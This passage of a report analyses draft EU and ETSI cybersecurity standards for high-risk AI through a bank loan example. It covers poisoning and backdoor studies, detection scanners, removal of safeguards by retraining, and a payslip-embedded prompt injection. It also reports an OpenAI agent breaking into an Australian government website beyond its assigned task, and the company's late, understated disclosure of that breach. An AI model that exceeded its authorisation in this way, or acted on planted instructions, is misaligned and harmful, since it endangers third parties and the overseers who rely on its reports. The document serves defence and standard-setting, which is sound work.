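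ETSI's provisions on threat modelling, under 5.1.3, are similar but have fewer steps. They require ("shall") developers and system operators to analyse threats and manage the risks, but only recommend ("should") including attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning or attempts to work out whose records a model learned from. A company could therefore conform to 5.1.3-1 with a threat model that omits these attacks, although another provision requires it to design systems that withstand them. A buyer should ask to see the threat model rather than accept a statement that one exists.

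Some of ETSI's provisions are more practical than anything in the public part of the European draft. The company must repeat the analysis whenever it introduces or changes a setting. Developers must manage the risks of functions that a system doesn't need. For example, if the bank's language model also accepts audio, that is an unnecessary entry point. Developers must also tell system operators about threats they cannot resolve, and system operators must tell end-users. The bank's reviewers would then learn that a payslip can contain hidden instructions, which they need to know before trusting a recommendation based on one.

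### Ranking the risks

Clause 9 covers how to decide which risks are relevant and which to accept. The draft defines a cybersecurity risk by combining the size of a loss or disruption with the probability of the incident that causes it. A common way to combine them is to multiply the expected number of incidents per year by the loss from each. The figures below are invented.

Suppose that 50 applicants a year get a bad loan by hiding instructions in a payslip, and each loan costs the bank €8,000. Suppose also that someone poisons the training data once every 20 years, which costs the bank €6 million in retraining, bad loans and compensation. The bank is considering buying a filter that blocks 80 per cent of the hidden instructions.

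| | Hidden instructions | Poisoned training data |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents per year | 50 | 0.05 |
| Loss per incident | €8,000 | €6 million |
| Expected loss per year | €400,000 | €300,000 |
| Expected loss per year with the filter | €80,000 | €300,000 |

Without the filter, hidden instructions are the larger risk. The filter reduces successful attacks to 10 a year and saves €320,000, so it is worth buying at, say, €60,000 a year. Poisoned training data then becomes the larger risk, and the bank should probably spend next on preventing it. Because each new control can change which risk is largest, the bank has to recalculate after adding one instead of working through its original list.

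Small changes in the estimates could alter the ranking, though. If poisoning happened every 15 years instead of every 20, the two risks would have been equal at the start, and no bank has enough experience of such attacks to tell those frequencies apart. The filter's success rate will also change as attackers adapt to it. If that rate fell to 25 per cent, the expected loss from hidden instructions would return to €300,000. The bank should write down the range it considers plausible for each number and check whether the ranking changes within those ranges.

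The calculation also leaves out harm to applicants. Suppose the poisoned model wrongly rejects 2 per cent of applicants for 60 working days before anyone notices. That is 1,200 people per incident, or an average of 60 a year. The hidden instructions cause no wrongful rejections, so poisoning was the larger risk to applicants from the beginning.

The draft contains both ways of measuring risk. It adopts the AI Act's general definition of risk, which is based on harm, but a note to its definition of cybersecurity risk ties that risk to harm to "an organization". The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 partly because of its concept of risk, so it could also object to this note when it assesses the finished standard. A provider should in any case total its own losses separately from harm to other people. The results of the analysis feed into the provider's wider risk management. CEN-CENELEC's *AI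 Risk Management* (2026), the draft standard prEN 18228, defines risk management in terms of health, safety and fundamental rights and expressly excludes risks to organisations themselves.

### Who counts as an attacker

The draft's definition of cybersecurity refers to "malicious third parties", a phrase from Recital 76 of the Act. Article 15(5) and the draft's introduction refer instead to "unauthorised third parties", and the introduction also mentions foreseeable misuse. Recitals explain a law but are not strictly binding, so the Article's wording should prevail. The choice of wording affects whom the bank includes in its analysis.

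Both phrases easily fit an outsider, such as an applicant who hides instructions in a payslip. The applicant is malicious, is not part of the bank, and is allowed to upload documents but not to give the system orders.

Misuse by an authorised user is harder to classify. Suppose a reviewer looks up a neighbour's debts out of curiosity. The reviewer has a valid login, exploits no weakness in the system and doesn't change how it behaves. The definition of AI cybersecurity hardly covers this, but the draft's definition of an attack does, because it includes "unauthorized use of an asset" and doesn't specify who carries it out. prEN 18228 also covers this case, since it requires providers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse and states that such misuse can be intentional.

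The term "third party" makes it unclear whether the definition covers insiders. An engineer who relabels old loans so that friends' applications will pass is malicious, but works for the bank, which is both provider and deployer. Read strictly, the definition would exclude one of the people best placed to poison the training data. However, Article 15(5) lists attacks on training data without limiting who carries them out, which suggests that insiders should be included. Including them is also practical, because when training data change under an engineer's account, the bank cannot tell at first whether the engineer did it or someone stole the password, and it needs the same protection in both cases.

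### A system that oversteps unprompted

The attackers described so far are all people, but an AI agent can also be an attacker. On 19 June 2026, an experimental OpenAI agent broke into a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that OpenAI had asked the agent, during internal training and evaluation, to find out how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in communities in Victoria. The agent lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

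The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian institute, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server through its public reporting page, without an account or password. It read program files and settings, retrieved data and wrote a test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed anyone's medical records. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledged that the company's models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to".

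OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August but did not email the agency that runs the site until 10 September. The email said there was no evidence of access to credentials, such as passwords or keys, but OpenAI's statement later that month listed credentials among what the agent had retrieved. The agency therefore began its own assessment from an account that understated the loss.

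The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls the incident the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents also breached the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and that Anthropic disclosed the same month that its agents had compromised the infrastructure of at least three organisations. Providers of agents can no longer assume that such breaches never happen.

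The European draft's definition of AI cybersecurity does not fit the breach. OpenAI faced no attacker, because no third party altered the agent's use or exploited a weakness in it. The website did have an intruder, but "malicious" poorly describes software that was looking for a figure on skin medicines. If the website had been a high-risk AI system, "unauthorised" would have covered the intrusion far more clearly. CEN-CENELEC could improve the definition by replacing "malicious" with "unauthorised", which the draft's introduction already uses.

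The case tests the draft's concepts, not OpenAI's compliance with the draft. The ability to break into websites doesn't by itself make a research agent a high-risk system. And, as Nolte and colleagues note, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems don't apply during development and testing unless the provider tests the system in real-world conditions.

CEN-CENELEC can reasonably reply that the cybersecurity draft is only one of several standards and that others deal with systems that go wrong by themselves. Article 15(4) of the Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults, including those from interaction with other systems. Nolte and colleagues point out that this is stricter than the requirement for cybersecurity. prEN 18228 adds a general process for identifying hazards, and its definition of foreseeable misuse includes interaction with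 other AI systems.

These texts cover only parts of the problem. A common robustness test compares a model's accuracy on normal and altered inputs, so an agent that breaks into a server to find the right answer could do very well on it. The definition of misuse also fits poorly, because OpenAI was using the agent for its intended purpose, research, and only the agent's methods were unauthorised. The hazard analysis in prEN 18228 fits better, but it covers damage to data only where this can affect health, safety or fundamental rights. A break-in that exposes aggregate statistics and program files might not qualify.

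ETSI's standard comes closer in provision 5.1.2-6, which requires developers and system operators to limit an AI system's permissions on other systems to what it needs. But the agent gained access to the server on its own, without the Australian government having granted it any permissions there.

A diligent provider could therefore deal with such behaviour under the other standards, but it would have to work out its duty from several of them. Nolte and colleagues criticise the AI Act's split between intentional and unintentional causes. The EU's Cybersecurity Act, an earlier law on certification, covers both under cybersecurity, whereas the AI Act assigns unintentional causes to robustness. This is awkward because the AI Act accepts Cybersecurity Act certificates as evidence of compliance with its own cybersecurity requirements.

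Without waiting for lawmakers to resolve this, the bank can add its own system to the list of possible threats and ask the same questions about it as about a fraudster. If the credit bureau's service is down, could the system try to get an applicant's income from an employer's payroll site? Which accounts and connections could it use, and who would notice? Live internet access was the decisive factor in OpenAI's case, and the company has since blocked it in its research environments.

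### Residual risk and alternative measures

The introduction to prEN 18282 states that it is not possible to eliminate all cybersecurity risks. This is true because, as Nolte and colleagues explain, nobody can anticipate every attack and attackers adapt to the defences they meet. Article 9(5) of the Act also allows some risk to remain, provided it is acceptable. ETSI warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even after the company has applied controls. A standard that required complete protection would be useless because no provider could honestly claim to meet it.

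prEN 18228 lets providers decide what is acceptable. It requires them to set objective criteria but doesn't specify acceptable levels, so two banks could run the same analysis and accept very different numbers of wrongful rejections. Some freedom is reasonable in a standard that covers every kind of AI system, but it means an assessor has to judge the criteria as well as whether the provider met them.

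The sentence on alternative measures for techniques that are "not reasonably attainable" is more of a problem, though the idea is sensible. The bank probably can't see all the training data for a language model it bought, so it can't search it all for planted examples. It could instead test the model for suspicious behaviour and restrict what the model can do. Without some flexibility, the standard might exclude most systems built on someone else's model.

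But the public text doesn't define "unattainable". A provider could argue that a technique is too expensive, or that its staff lack the skills. ETSI is stricter in a comparable case. A system operator that uses a poorly documented or poorly secured component must justify the choice in writing, assess the risk, apply controls to reduce it and share the documentation with end-users. The European draft's introduction states only one condition, a written justification. The permission is also outside the numbered clauses, so a provider who relies on it to depart from a "shall" might lose the presumption of conformity.

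As written, the sentence is a loophole, although CEN-CENELEC could close it fairly easily. Under its scope, the draft is meant to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal, and clause 5 has a heading for required outcomes. A numbered clause could require that any alternative achieve the same outcome and that the provider prove this by testing. CEN-CENELEC could also apply the definition of the state of the art in prEN 18228, which is practice currently and generally accepted as good, so that a provider could not call a technique unattainable if most of its competitors use it.

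Until the final text appears, the bank should follow that stricter version. For each alternative, it should record which technique it rejected and why, what it did instead, the test results, the remaining risk and the date of the next review. Being unable to inspect the supplier's training data would be a good reason to reject a technique, but the filter's €60,000 cost would be a bad one, because the bank calculated that the filter saves €320,000 a year.

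## Protecting data, models and settings from modification

After ranking its risks, the bank still has to prevent unauthorized changes to the system and detect any that occur. Attackers can tamper with the data an AI system learns from, the ready-made components it builds on, the finished model in storage, or the instructions and settings that control it.

### Four points of attack

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training examples so that the model learns something false. Often the attacker wants to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a rare phrase. The model passes ordinary tests because the testers don't know the trigger. The draft standard prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), extends the term "data poisoning" to data that a system looks up while running. For example,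 if a bank's language model consults an archive of lending rules, a forged rule in that archive counts as data poisoning, even though the model itself has not changed.

Model poisoning, or tampering with ready-made components, can happen before the buyer is involved. The bank bought its language model, and the supplier may have adapted a model that another company trained on text from the web. Poisoning at any of these stages can affect the model the bank uses. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, concludes that no single organisation can realistically vet all the outside data and models it relies on.

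An intruder who reaches the bank's file store can replace a finished model or alter its weights, the numbers that training produced. A model file can also carry ordinary malware, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that loading such a file can run the attacker's code. Malware scanners are the usual defence, but they don't examine what the weights make the model do.

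Changing the configuration is the easiest attack. CEN-CENELEC defines configuration as the parameters, system prompts, execution settings and integration settings that influence a model's behaviour. A system prompt is the standing instruction a model receives before any user's input. Someone with the bank's administrator password but no knowledge of machine learning could add a sentence telling the language model to accept any income figure from a certain employer, and the change would work immediately.

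Clause 10 of the European draft has headings for data poisoning and model poisoning but none for altering a stored model or its configuration, probably because these count as conventional security. A provider that plans its protection from the headings could overlook the last two threats. ETSI's EN 304 223 has provisions relevant to all four.

### Retraining that removes safeguards

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as help with building a weapon. Anyone who holds the weights can undo this by training the model further on examples in which it complies. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for measuring resistance to such tampering, compares 21 models under nine attacks. The paper notes that inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but the best defences have withstood only several hundred when other researchers attacked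 them. A buyer should therefore give little weight to a defence that only its inventor has tested.

Protection from modification matters most for open-weight models, which developers publish as files that anyone can download. According to *Guardrails Under Test*, a commentary on terrorist misuse of AI from CTC at West Point, developers can update, restrict or withdraw a closed model and see who is using it for what, but they cannot recall an open-weight model, which runs on the user's own computers. In the commentary's pilot tests, open models that people had altered to stop them refusing requests had almost no guardrails left.

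A standard can require the developer of an open model to test and document it before release. After release, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. A licence can forbid harmful changes, but the developer usually can't detect breaches. ETSI accepts that some of its provisions for developers apply less well to open-source models. It also notes that a system operator that changes a system can become a provider under the AI Act, which puts the duty on whoever made the change. That duty is much harder to enforce against an anonymous fraudster with a rented server than against a bank.

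Open weights have security advantages for an honest deployer. A bank that uses AI to read payslips, for example, could keep its own copy of an open model, which no supplier can change without the bank's knowledge, and examine the weights for backdoors. If it rents a closed model over the internet, it gets the supplier's corrections without effort but has to trust the supplier about what is running. An open model from a careful developer could well be the safer choice for this task, since the bank controls who uses it and has little to fear from someone removing the model's safeguards.

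### Five kinds of measure against poisoned loan data

Clause 10 of the draft has headings for measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each attack named in the AI Act. The public part of the draft defines only "detect" and "control", so the other three words have their ordinary meanings here.

Suppose someone steals an engineer's password and changes 200 defaulted loans in the training database to "repaid". The borrowers all listed the same small company as their employer. At the next retraining, the scoring model learns to predict that people who work there will repay, and the attacker's accomplices apply for loans, naming the company as their employer.

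| Measure | In the loan system | Nearest ETSI provisions | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Restrict who can change loan records, and check records before training | Separate development environments (5.2.2-3); checks on data (5.2.1-4.1) | shall |
| Detect | Compare the new model's scores with the old one's | Analysis of logs (5.4.2-2); monitoring of performance (5.4.2-4) | should |
| Respond | Stop retraining, lock the account, switch models | Tested incident plan (5.2.2-5) | shall |
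| Resolve | Remove the false records and restore a clean model | Origin of public data (5.2.4-2) | shall |
| | | Restorable known good state (5.2.1-3.1) | should |
| Control | Limit what a wrong score can cost | Minimal permissions on other systems (5.1.2-6) | shall |

Separate environments would keep an intruder on the bank's public website away from the training data, but they wouldn't stop this attacker, because the engineer whose password was stolen needs access to the loan records. The bank could require a second person to approve changes to old records. Better still, before each retraining it could compare every "repaid" label with its payment ledger, which the engineers cannot edit. ETSI requires developers to repeat their data checks when they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning, as the bank does whenever it retrains on its reviewers' decisions.

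The ledger would not expose a patient fraud ring that took out small loans in the company's name and repaid them, because every record would be accurate. The model would still learn the wrong pattern from those records. The separate European standard on data appears to have been written with both cases in mind. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025) outlines one clause on poisoned data, which would fit the ring's loans, and another on poisoned annotations, which would fit the false labels. Both clauses refer to the cybersecurity standard, so the practical advice will have to come from there.

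The draft defines detection as identifying attacks or attempted attacks, which can happen during training, deployment or operation. After each retraining, the bank could run the old and new models on the same few thousand applications, including some invented ones for each employer in its records, and compare the scores. A jump for one small company would stand out, even though the model's overall accuracy would barely change. ETSI requires system operators to keep logs but only recommends analysing them, so a company that never reads its logs can still conform. This is a weakness in the standard, because ETSI expects poisoned data to be discovered after training, "if at all".

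When the bank finds the false records, it has to keep lending. Each of its four reviewers handles 250 applications in an eight-hour day, which leaves less than two minutes per application. At that speed, they can't assess applicants without a score, so the bank needs a fallback model and should practise switching to it.

The bank can restore a clean model only if it has kept a version from before the attack. If it retrains monthly and discovers the attack after six months, the last six versions are all suspect, so keeping only three would leave it with nothing to restore. It should therefore keep old versions for longer than an attack could plausibly go unnoticed. It also has to remove or at least recheck the reviewers' decisions from those six months, because the reviewers were looking at poisoned recommendations. ETSI requires a recovery plan but only recommends that a known good state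 be restorable, and without such a state the plan is of little use against poisoning.

Provenance records do the same job for data from the web. Under provision 5.2.4-2, developers must document where public training data came from, how they obtained it and how the model uses it. ETSI recommends recording at least the source, such as the address of each page, and the date and time of collection. Suppose someone reports that attackers controlled a financial news site from 3 to 9 May. A developer with full records can quickly find the pages it copied that week. If it had recorded only "news websites", it would have to discard everything from the site or risk keeping pages the attackers had changed.

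The draft defines a control as something that limits, contains or manages the consequences of an attack over time. For example, the bank could cap its total lending to new applicants from any one small employer until a senior reviewer has looked at them. The cap would limit the loss even if nobody discovered the poisoning. IsecT similarly says in its commentary on ISO/IEC 27090 that general-purpose controls can still help against attacks that nobody has noticed.

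### What a hash proves

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from the entire contents of a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character code for a file of any size. Changing one digit in a model with billions of weights produces a completely different code, and a good method makes it impractical to construct another file with the same code.

The bank can calculate the hash of the file it received and compare it with the hash the supplier must release under ETSI's provision 5.2.4-1.2. If they match, the bank has the file the supplier hashed. It can then record the hash of the version it approved and check the model against it each time the system starts, so that the system will not load a model someone has swapped in.

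A matching hash doesn't show that the training data were clean, since a supplier can publish a correct hash of a poisoned model. It also doesn't always show who made the file, because an intruder who controls the supplier's download page can replace both the model and its hash. ETSI says the purpose of hashes is to verify authenticity, but a hash does this only if it is digitally signed or arrives by a route the attacker doesn't control. The provision requires neither. The bank should ask for signed hashes in the contract.

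A hash also protects only the files it covers. If an administrator lowers the approval score, the model's hash stays the same, so the bank should hash its system prompt and settings as well. Because these often change for good reasons, the bank also needs a log of who changed what, when and with whose approval, stored where administrators can't edit it. Provision 5.2.4-3 only recommends such a log for changes to prompts and configuration. But provision 5.1.2-3 requires an audit trail that includes the life-cycle management of prompts, and a developer could hardly provide one without recording changes, so a buyer can reasonably treat the log of prompt changes as mandatory.

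### How much poison an attacker needs

In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities showed that it could be badly misleading to express the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data. Researchers used to do this, and the percentages were reassuring for large models, because even 0.1 per cent of their training data is an enormous amount of text.

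For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the training data. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The attack succeeded if a model wrote normally until the trigger appeared and then produced gibberish.

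The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035 per cent for the smallest model.

The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model to a task. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even when the team increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. This result is more relevant to a bank that fine-tunes a language model on its own payslips. Neither result shows how many poisoned examples it would take to compromise the bank's scoring model, which learns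 from loan records rather than text.

Gibberish is only a nuisance, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from the initial training survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues tested this with a more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent were poison, and then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The poisoned documents looked like ordinary technical writing and stated as fact that a certain trigger called for a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's website.

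When the trigger was a folder name that could occur naturally on the victim's computer, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of test prompts. The rate was 51.9 per cent for the middle model and 13.1 per cent for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string of characters that the attacker had to plant in the agent's input, the largest model's rate was only 10.5 per cent. Without a trigger, the models practically never issued the command. They also did about as well as clean models in tests of ability (58.5 against 58.3 per cent on average for the largest model after its initial training), so a buyer who tests only ability will not notice the backdoor. ETSI requires companies to re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use, but this offers little protection if the evaluations measure only ability.

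These results also show that 250 poisoned documents are too few for some purposes. The 0.1 per cent of the data that was poisoned in this experiment came to about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the success rate fell to 1.4 per cent in a single training run. Because Hu and colleagues kept the size of the training data fixed, their experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share. A serious backdoor that survives later training probably requires far more poisoned documents than one that makes a model produce gibberish, though still a tiny part of the data.

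An attacker also has to get poisoned documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) used simulated comments to estimate how often a comment posted on a web page would end up in that data. Of 181,857 pages, 3.4 per cent had comment sections. Text extraction preserved 71.9 per cent of the planted comments, and 5.5 per cent of those passed the usual filters for language and quality. Together, these rates imply that an attacker would succeed on about 0.13 per cent of pages. Getting 250 poisoned documents into the data would therefore require trying about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting.

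Graf and colleagues also trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival. After clean instruction training, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the bias, while the 709-million-parameter model kept less than 15 per cent. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable, even though the two sets of models overlap in size. The type of behaviour may explain the difference. Ordinary instruction training gives a model many chances to unlearn a general preference for one company, but almost never includes the trigger for a hidden rule.

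### Looking for a backdoor in a finished model

Defenders can screen data before training, limit the influence of suspicious examples during training, or examine the finished model, according to *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026). A bank that buys a model can only examine the finished model, and it needs the weights to do so.

Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, and Microsoft's scanner uses this to search for the trigger. It prompts the model with the special markers that normally frame a conversation, which can make the model reproduce parts of those examples, including the trigger. It then looks for suspicious strings in the output and ranks them by how strongly they affect the model. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt, and it often works even when part of it is missing.

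The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed hidden response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). These results are good, but 13 clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still clear all 13 about once in 18 trials. Microsoft says the scanner works less well when the hidden behaviour varies, as with a model that writes insecure code, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

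Memorised text may also be hard to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of the sampling idea on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter, in which only one of 512 outputs had anything to do with the backdoor. The test used random sampling rather than Microsoft's complete scanner, so it doesn't show that the scanner would have failed, but it suggests that a quick scan that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

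Another approach reads the trigger from the weights without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. The method was less reliable against attackers who trained their models to evade it. It may also work less well on larger models, since Reese and colleagues found that analysing weights became much less effective as models grew. In their programme, working backwards to reconstruct the trigger was arguably the most successful method, although it takes far more computing power.

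Some poisoned models have no trigger phrase. An attacker might make a model recommend a certain product whenever someone asks for a summary, so that the task itself sets off the behaviour. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) studied 216 such models, each fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The method compares a fine-tuned model with the original, picks the three tasks on which they differ most, and looks for content that recurs in the fine-tuned model's answers but never appears in the original's. It works across a range of attacks and raises few false alarms. However, the auditor needs access to the original model and a list of tasks that includes the poisoned one. The original must also be free of the planted bias, because a bias present in both models would not show up as a difference.

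The bank may be unable to remove a backdoor even after finding it. According to Reese and colleagues, removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance is an unsolved problem, because defenders cannot be sure that nothing remains. The bank should therefore replace a poisoned model with a clean version rather than try to repair it. This is another reason for ETSI to require, rather than just recommend, that systems can be restored to a known good state.

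### Why checking a percentage of the data is not enough

The percentage of bad records is still useful for judging the general quality of training data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that a language model's overall performance declines as the share of corrupted text grows. A limit on that percentage therefore makes sense under Article 10 of the AI Act, which requires training data to be as free of errors as possible, but it can offer almost no protection against a backdoor.

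The largest model in the 2025 study was trained on 260 billion tokens, or 260 million documents, assuming about 1,000 tokens per document. A rule that allowed up to 0.1 per cent of documents to be suspicious would let through 260,000 of them, more than a thousand times the 250 that were enough to plant the gibberish backdoor.

If a rule required the provider to inspect a random 1 per cent of the documents, the chance that the sample included at least one of the 250 poisoned documents would be 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. But the provider would have to read 2.6 million documents, and the inspectors would have to recognise the poison. If they recognised one poisoned document in ten, the chance of noticing any would fall to about 22 per cent. Even if they recognised every poisoned document in the sample, they would find only two or three of the 250 on average, so they could detect the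 attack but would leave most of the poison in the data. A team could read a fixed sample of 10,000 documents, but the chance that it included a poisoned one would be only about 1 per cent.

Automatic filters can examine all the data, but attackers can compensate by planting more poisoned documents. A filter that removed 90 per cent of them would leave 25 out of 250, well below the 100 that failed in the experiments. An attacker who planted 2,500 would still have 250 left. By Graf and colleagues' estimate, that attacker would have to try about 1.9 million web pages instead of 190,000. Making an attack take ten times as much effort is worthwhile, but a standard shouldn't treat filtering as proof that the data are clean.

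CEN-CENELEC should therefore not base a pass mark on the percentage of data a provider has checked. The final standard could instead require the provider to show that it can trace any reported source through its training data, restore a model from before the attack, and limit the damage a poisoned model could do in the meantime. An assessor could test this by declaring a random source poisoned and timing how long the provider takes to get a clean model running.

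## Preventing forbidden use and hostile takeover

A system that nobody has tampered with can still do harm. A fraudster might ask a chatbot for fifty convincing fake payslips. This is forbidden use, because the system does what its user wants and helps them cheat someone else. A loan applicant might also hide an instruction in a payslip so that the Frankfurt bank's system recommends a loan it should refuse. This is a hostile takeover, because an outsider turns the system against the people who rely on it.

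*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) similarly distinguishes jailbreaks, in which users try to get around the limits a model's designer has set, from prompt injections, in which someone else steers the system away from what its user wants. Some defences work against only one of these. For example, checking passwords doesn't stop a fraudster who pays for a subscription, and telling users which purposes are banned has no effect on an instruction inside a document.

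### How a use becomes forbidden

Some uses of AI are illegal whatever the provider and its customers agree. Fraud and harassment are crimes with or without AI, and Article 5 of the AI Act bans a short list of practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring and, except for medical or safety reasons, inferring employees' emotions from their faces or voices. If the bank used cameras to detect when its four reviewers were bored, it would break the law even if the software worked perfectly.

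A provider narrows the permitted uses further when it states what a system is for. The Act calls this the intended purpose, which the provider sets out in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the instructions. If the bank sold its loan system to a property company that used it to screen tenants, that use would fall outside the intended purpose without breaching any of the bans in Article 5.

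Providers also write usage policies, which are part of their contracts with customers. A policy can forbid legal things, such as writing election leaflets. It binds only the customers who accept it. The usual penalty for breaking it is a closed account, but a fraudster can open another.

Security standards contain little on any of this. EN 304 223 recommends that developers and system operators make end-users aware of prohibited uses ("should", provision 5.1.4-5). It requires system operators to give guidance on appropriate use, including the system's limitations and the ways it might fail ("shall", provision 5.3.1-2.1). A company can therefore conform without telling end-users which uses are prohibited. ETSI also defines guardrails as predefined rules that limit a system's outputs and behaviour, but its provisions mention them only once, in a recommendation on documentation, and none requires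 a company to have them.

Telling people what is forbidden helps a reviewer who doesn't realise that looking up a neighbour breaks the rules, though it won't stop a fraudster. The bank can also hardly discipline someone for breaking a rule it never mentioned. ETSI's choice of "should" is hard to defend, since a "shall" would require system operators to write little more than a page of text.

### Controls on users

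The bank can make some misuse impossible by letting reviewers open only the applications assigned to them, so that they cannot look up a neighbour's debts. ETSI requires companies to evaluate their access controls and identify measures to protect their interfaces, models and data (5.2.2-1), but lets them choose the measures. Access control prevents less misuse of a public chatbot, because anyone can sign up, but the provider can reserve risky functions for customers whose identity and business it has checked.

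Rate limits cap how much anyone can do in a given time. Each reviewer handles 250 applications a day, so a limit of 300 would rarely get in the way. Someone who stole a reviewer's password would need more than two years to copy a year's 250,000 applications. The limit wouldn't prevent small-scale misuse, though, and a fraudster may need only one fake payslip.

Output filters check a system's output before the user sees it. They work well when the forbidden content has a recognisable form, such as a credit card number, but they can't detect how the user intends to use the output. The same letter demanding payment by Friday could be a genuine reminder or part of a scam.

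Monitoring can reveal patterns that no single request shows. For example, 400 invoices from 400 invented companies suggest fraud, even if each one looks innocent on its own. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar example: listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine, but together they can amount to a ransomware attack. However, monitoring usually detects misuse only after it has begun. It also requires the provider to keep and examine what customers write, which honest customers may reasonably dislike.

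### Removing dangerous material from training

All these controls depend on the provider running the system. A developer that publishes a model's weights loses these controls, and anyone who downloads the model can train it to stop refusing requests. One remaining option is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model learns less about how to cause harm.

British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that its safeguards did not block requests for help with hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model announced in October 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. It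 then compared the new model with a version trained without the cuts, using its own test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts lowered the model's score by 9.5 percentage points, about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do, and it succeeded on this test, since only the uncut version would have beaten DeepSeek's model. But a criminal who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro still gets a far better hacking assistant than the previous model. The cuts probably had a limited effect because exploiting software uses the same skills as writing it, and Moonshot was trying to improve those skills. On a test of coding agents, the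 new model scored 65.7 per cent, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 per cent.

EN 304 223 has no provision for developers to limit a model's dangerous abilities. The closest is provision 5.1.3-1.2, on superfluous functions. A model that reads payslips doesn't need to be able to break into a browser, so a buyer could ask the developer to treat hacking skills as a superfluous function.

### An instruction hidden in a payslip

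CEN-CENELEC's draft standard prEN 18282 makes the usual distinction between direct prompt injection, where the attacker gives an instruction to the system, and indirect prompt injection, where the attacker plants it in data the system processes later. Both aim to influence the system's behaviour "contrary to its intended use".

These definitions do not correspond to the distinction between forbidden use and hostile takeover. A fraudster who types a trick to get past a chatbot's refusals commits direct prompt injection, so the draft treats at least some forbidden use as an attack. A loan applicant who types an instruction into the application form also commits direct prompt injection, but putting the same instruction in a payslip is indirect injection. The bank should guard against both equally.

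Suppose the applicant adds a line to the payslip that a person would not notice but software can read. The line tells any AI system to report a higher income. The bank's upload page accepts the file, since applicants are supposed to upload payslips. Software then extracts the text and passes it to the language model, together with the bank's instructions and the application form. The model may treat the applicant's line as one more instruction and report €5,200 a month instead of €2,600.

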